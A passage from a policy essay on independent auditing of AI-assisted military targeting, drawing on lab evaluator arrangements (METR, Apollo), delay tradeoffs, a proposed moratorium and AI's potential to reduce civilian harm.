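In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic's reasoning would apply to a military too. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or has commercial value, so it shows the information to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report.

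Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even a short redaction can remove the main reason for believing a conclusion. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right that Apollo, another evaluator, secured in its work with OpenAI. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside the company and may publicly describe the limits on their work.

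Auditors of military AI would need the same right. The Pentagon would redact parts of their reports, and readers should at least know when a reassuring conclusion depends on evidence they cannot see.

The terms vary a lot, even for one evaluator. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. For its November programme, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, and provides a secure on-site workspace. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangement much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators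 but agrees it falls short of Altman's pledge.

These companies give evaluators access voluntarily. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it has close ties to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A law could prevent a military from revoking an auditor's access, but auditors who had served in that military would still have ties to it.

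A pilot would show whether auditors can get what they need. Congress could clear six people to work in one targeting cell for four months and have them list every record they asked for and didn't get. The pilot would provide much less evidence about leaks, because six people working for four months add up to only two person-years. Even if none of them leaked anything, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 leaks per person-year. The long records of the nuclear safety board and the congressional committees are better evidence, particularly if someone compared them with leaks by the agencies' own staff.

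### Speed

Auditors test software and run exercises before operations, and they sample past decisions afterwards. This work takes up analysts' time but does not delay strikes. Only checks during an operation, such as a second reviewer or a minimum review period, cause delays. Critics who object that audits slow down a war are confusing these two kinds of checking.

Audits before operations can delay new software, though. Hegseth wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which would rule out a six-week audit of each one. A short test after each update would fit that schedule but would not be sufficient, because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues about AI companies. But a unit's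 staffing, screens and orders probably change less often than its models, so auditors could examine those more slowly.

Whether a check within an operation is worth the delay depends on what happens to the target in the meantime. Suppose reviewers are about to approve 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong. A second reviewer would catch 25 of the wrong ones, but the delay would cause the force to lose some of the 950 real targets.

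| Kind of target | Real targets lost to the delay | Wrong strikes prevented | Real targets lost per wrong strike prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, none of which move | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Units that seldom move (1% lost) | About 10 | 25 | 0.4 |
| Mobile launchers (10% lost) | 95 | 25 | 3.8 |

In general, if *q* is the share of nominations that are wrong, *k* the share of those that the extra check catches, and *d* the share of real targets lost to the delay, the check is worthwhile when

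*q* × *k* × harm from a wrong strike > (1 − *q*) × *d* × harm from losing a real target.

The figures are invented, and they leave out real targets that the second reviewer rejects by mistake, but they still show why a single rule for all targets would work poorly. The delay does almost no harm when the target is a building. But when the targets are launchers that may be about to fire on a city, a commander could reasonably refuse to miss nearly four of them to prevent one wrong strike.

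Küsters and Conradie write that people who claim military necessity for unconstrained AI targeting routinely offer no evidence. That claim does need evidence, but so does the claim that slower review would do little military harm. Analysts could get this evidence from targeting logs by working out how long each past target stayed in place after it was nominated, and so what share of targets would have been lost by waiting ten minutes.

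Another objection draws on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is hard to regulate early, because nobody yet understands its effects, or late, because everyone has come to depend on it. Küsters and Conradie reply that researchers had identified automation bias and opacity years before these systems were used in war. The dilemma is also less of a problem for audits than for fixed rules, since an audit helps supply the knowledge that early regulators lack.

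### Adversaries who accept no audit

China and Russia are unlikely to let outsiders examine how they choose targets. Küsters and Conradie state the resulting objection before they answer it. If Western forces review AI nominations carefully and their adversaries do not, only the Western forces bear the burden. An adversary also cannot see whether a Western promise of careful review is genuine, so the promise, which game theorists call cheap talk, gives the adversary no reason to act differently.

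The objection is strong against treaties, in which each side gives something up in return for the other's restraint, but weaker against audits, because their main benefit does not depend on what the enemy does. Air forces, for example, investigate their own crashes without waiting for rivals to do the same.

Part of the reply is legal. Küsters and Conradie point out that an enemy's killing of civilians does not cancel a state's own duty to avoid unlawful civilian deaths, and a Just Security article on protective emblems such as the red cross makes the same point. This means armed forces must take precautions, but the law of armed conflict does not require outside audit to be one of them. A government could accept the legal reply and still prefer to check itself, so the argument for outside audit also needs the claim that self-checking fails.

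Küsters and Conradie also appeal to self-interest, arguing that in each case they discuss, avoiding the error would have saved resources and protected the country's credibility. That is probably true, but it leaves out the real targets that careful review may let escape. The appeal works better for audits that look for both false identifications and missed targets. A commander facing an armoured attack, for example, would badly want to know if the software misses most tanks in snow.

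An audited military would still face two disadvantages that an unaudited enemy would not. The enemy could study whatever the auditors publish, and any delay from extra checks would matter more against a well-armed opponent than it did in Gaza. Exercises could measure the effect of the delay. Two similar brigades, only one of them using the extra checks, would face the same opposing force, and umpires would count the real targets each brigade hit, the wrong targets it hit, and its own losses. The brigades would have to repeat the exercise several times, because luck could easily decide a single run.

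Küsters and Conradie also worry that appeals to military necessity can weaken a government's commitment to the law faster than its parliament can react. They therefore want Western states to pair their own rules with commitments that rivals could verify. A government might find it easier to defend audits to voters if it presents them as a way to fight better.

### Audits that reassure without checking

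Auditors can come to rubber-stamp decisions for the same reasons officers do. Gyges writes that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. This goes too far, since METR told the public how much Anthropic had redacted. But a weak auditor can be worse than none if legislators stop asking questions because they think the auditor is asking them.

An honest audit could also make analysts less careful, since the West Point cadets deferred more to advisers described as thoroughly tested. If analysts relaxed enough, they would let through as many errors as before, even if the software had improved. Auditors could reduce this risk by giving analysts a list of cases where the software fails instead of a certificate.

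Viveros Álvarez warns that advertised success rates may mislead the public about systems that keep changing, and that even a low error rate could put thousands of civilians at risk when software produces so many targets.

A deeper objection is that audits would make an unacceptable practice respectable. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) argues that phrases such as "surgical strikes" and "precision targeting" shape how people understand and justify violence. The phrase "independently audited" could do the same. If outside auditors had confirmed the reported 90 per cent accuracy of Lavender, officials could have quoted the finding in defence of the whole campaign, even though it would have had no bearing on how many civilian deaths the Israeli army reportedly accepted in each strike. Auditors would need to examine the limits on civilian harm as well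 as the error rate, or state prominently that they had not.

Researchers can measure rubber-stamping by auditors in the same way as rubber-stamping by analysts. Someone outside the audit body could hide known faults in a test copy of a system and count how many the auditors find. Legitimisation is harder to measure, but researchers could check whether critical findings ever led a force to suspend a system or change a threshold, and whether parliamentary questions stopped after favourable ones.

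### The call for a moratorium

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign it co-founded, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as "the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states met several conditions. Systems could not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. They would have to work at a speed and scale that people can mentally keep up with, and no life-and-death decision could be automated in practice. Systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states would have to be open about their use.

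Human Rights Watch accepts audits and asks states to develop common good practice for them. It disagrees with supporters of audit alone about whether a military may use a system in the meantime. A moratorium requires the military to meet the conditions first, whereas audit alone lets it keep using the system while auditors gather evidence, some of it from strikes that killed the wrong people. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces must not use the battlefield to find out how a system behaves, and that withdrawing a system afterwards is not a sufficient safeguard.

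This is a serious objection, but the proposal leaves it unclear when AI is the "basis" of a decision. If an analyst confirmed a software label with a fresh photograph and a human source, lawyers could argue about whether the label or the other evidence was the basis. The conditions also set no minimum level of reliability, so someone would have to decide when a system had met them. If each military decided for itself, it could end the moratorium whenever it wanted. A moratorium would therefore need an independent auditor as much as continued use would.

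### Whether AI can spare civilians

A moratorium would also lead to more deaths if people choose targets worse without AI than with it. Misidentification already caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in the Afghanistan study that Crootof cites. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, argue that the debate has concentrated on stopping AI from being indiscriminate and has neglected how AI could protect people. A summary of their work with the same title (2021) draws on several thousand real incidents and sorts civilian harm into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification, each a separate problem that software might help with.

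Much of the trouble arises because military intelligence concentrates on the enemy and targeting staff don't look for civilians. CNA, the research organisation that published the 2022 study, calls the civilian environment a blind spot. In most of the incidents it analysed, forces failed to notice civilians near the target, mistook them for fighters or did not recognise humanitarian work.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Targeting Workbench, a Palantir program that the US Air Force already uses, which can search documents, videos and social media posts for signs of civilians. Staff do not have time to review all of this material themselves. Such a search might well have found the school in Minab, which had its own website. Just Security's article recommends training software to recognise protective emblems as an achievable first step.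 This is harder because aid organisations use many different logos, and an enemy might illegally paint a red cross on an ammunition truck.

Küsters and Conradie accept that AI could reduce civilian casualties in theory, but find no evidence that it is doing so. Hudson also allows that greater precision is possible in principle, depending on how old the data is and whether people have time to challenge the output. The Somalia study could not have detected a modest benefit, so the lack of evidence is weak proof that no benefit exists. The two sides are also partly discussing different things, since Lewis and Ilachinski ask what armed forces could do with AI and the critics describe what they have done with it so far.

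Large claims about the benefits of better software call for caution. If misidentification causes half of all incidents, and better software prevents a third of the misidentifications, the number of incidents falls by a sixth. If a force then used the software to carry out 20 per cent more strikes, the number of incidents would return to its original level, even though each strike would be safer for civilians.

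Researchers could first run a civilian-detection tool on the files that staff had before past strikes, including many strikes that harmed nobody, and count how often it raised justified and false alarms. They could then run a field trial that randomly assigned some units to use the tool and others to work without it. They would need to report civilian harm both per strike and in total, since one could fall while the other rose.

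The answer may also depend on the kind of software, which would allow a narrower moratorium than the one Human Rights Watch proposes. A state could suspend software that nominates targets and keep software that only warns against strikes, for instance by flagging that a building may be a school. A false alarm might let a real target escape, but it would not add a building to the target list. The software could still do harm if staff began to treat the lack of a warning as proof that nobody was inside.
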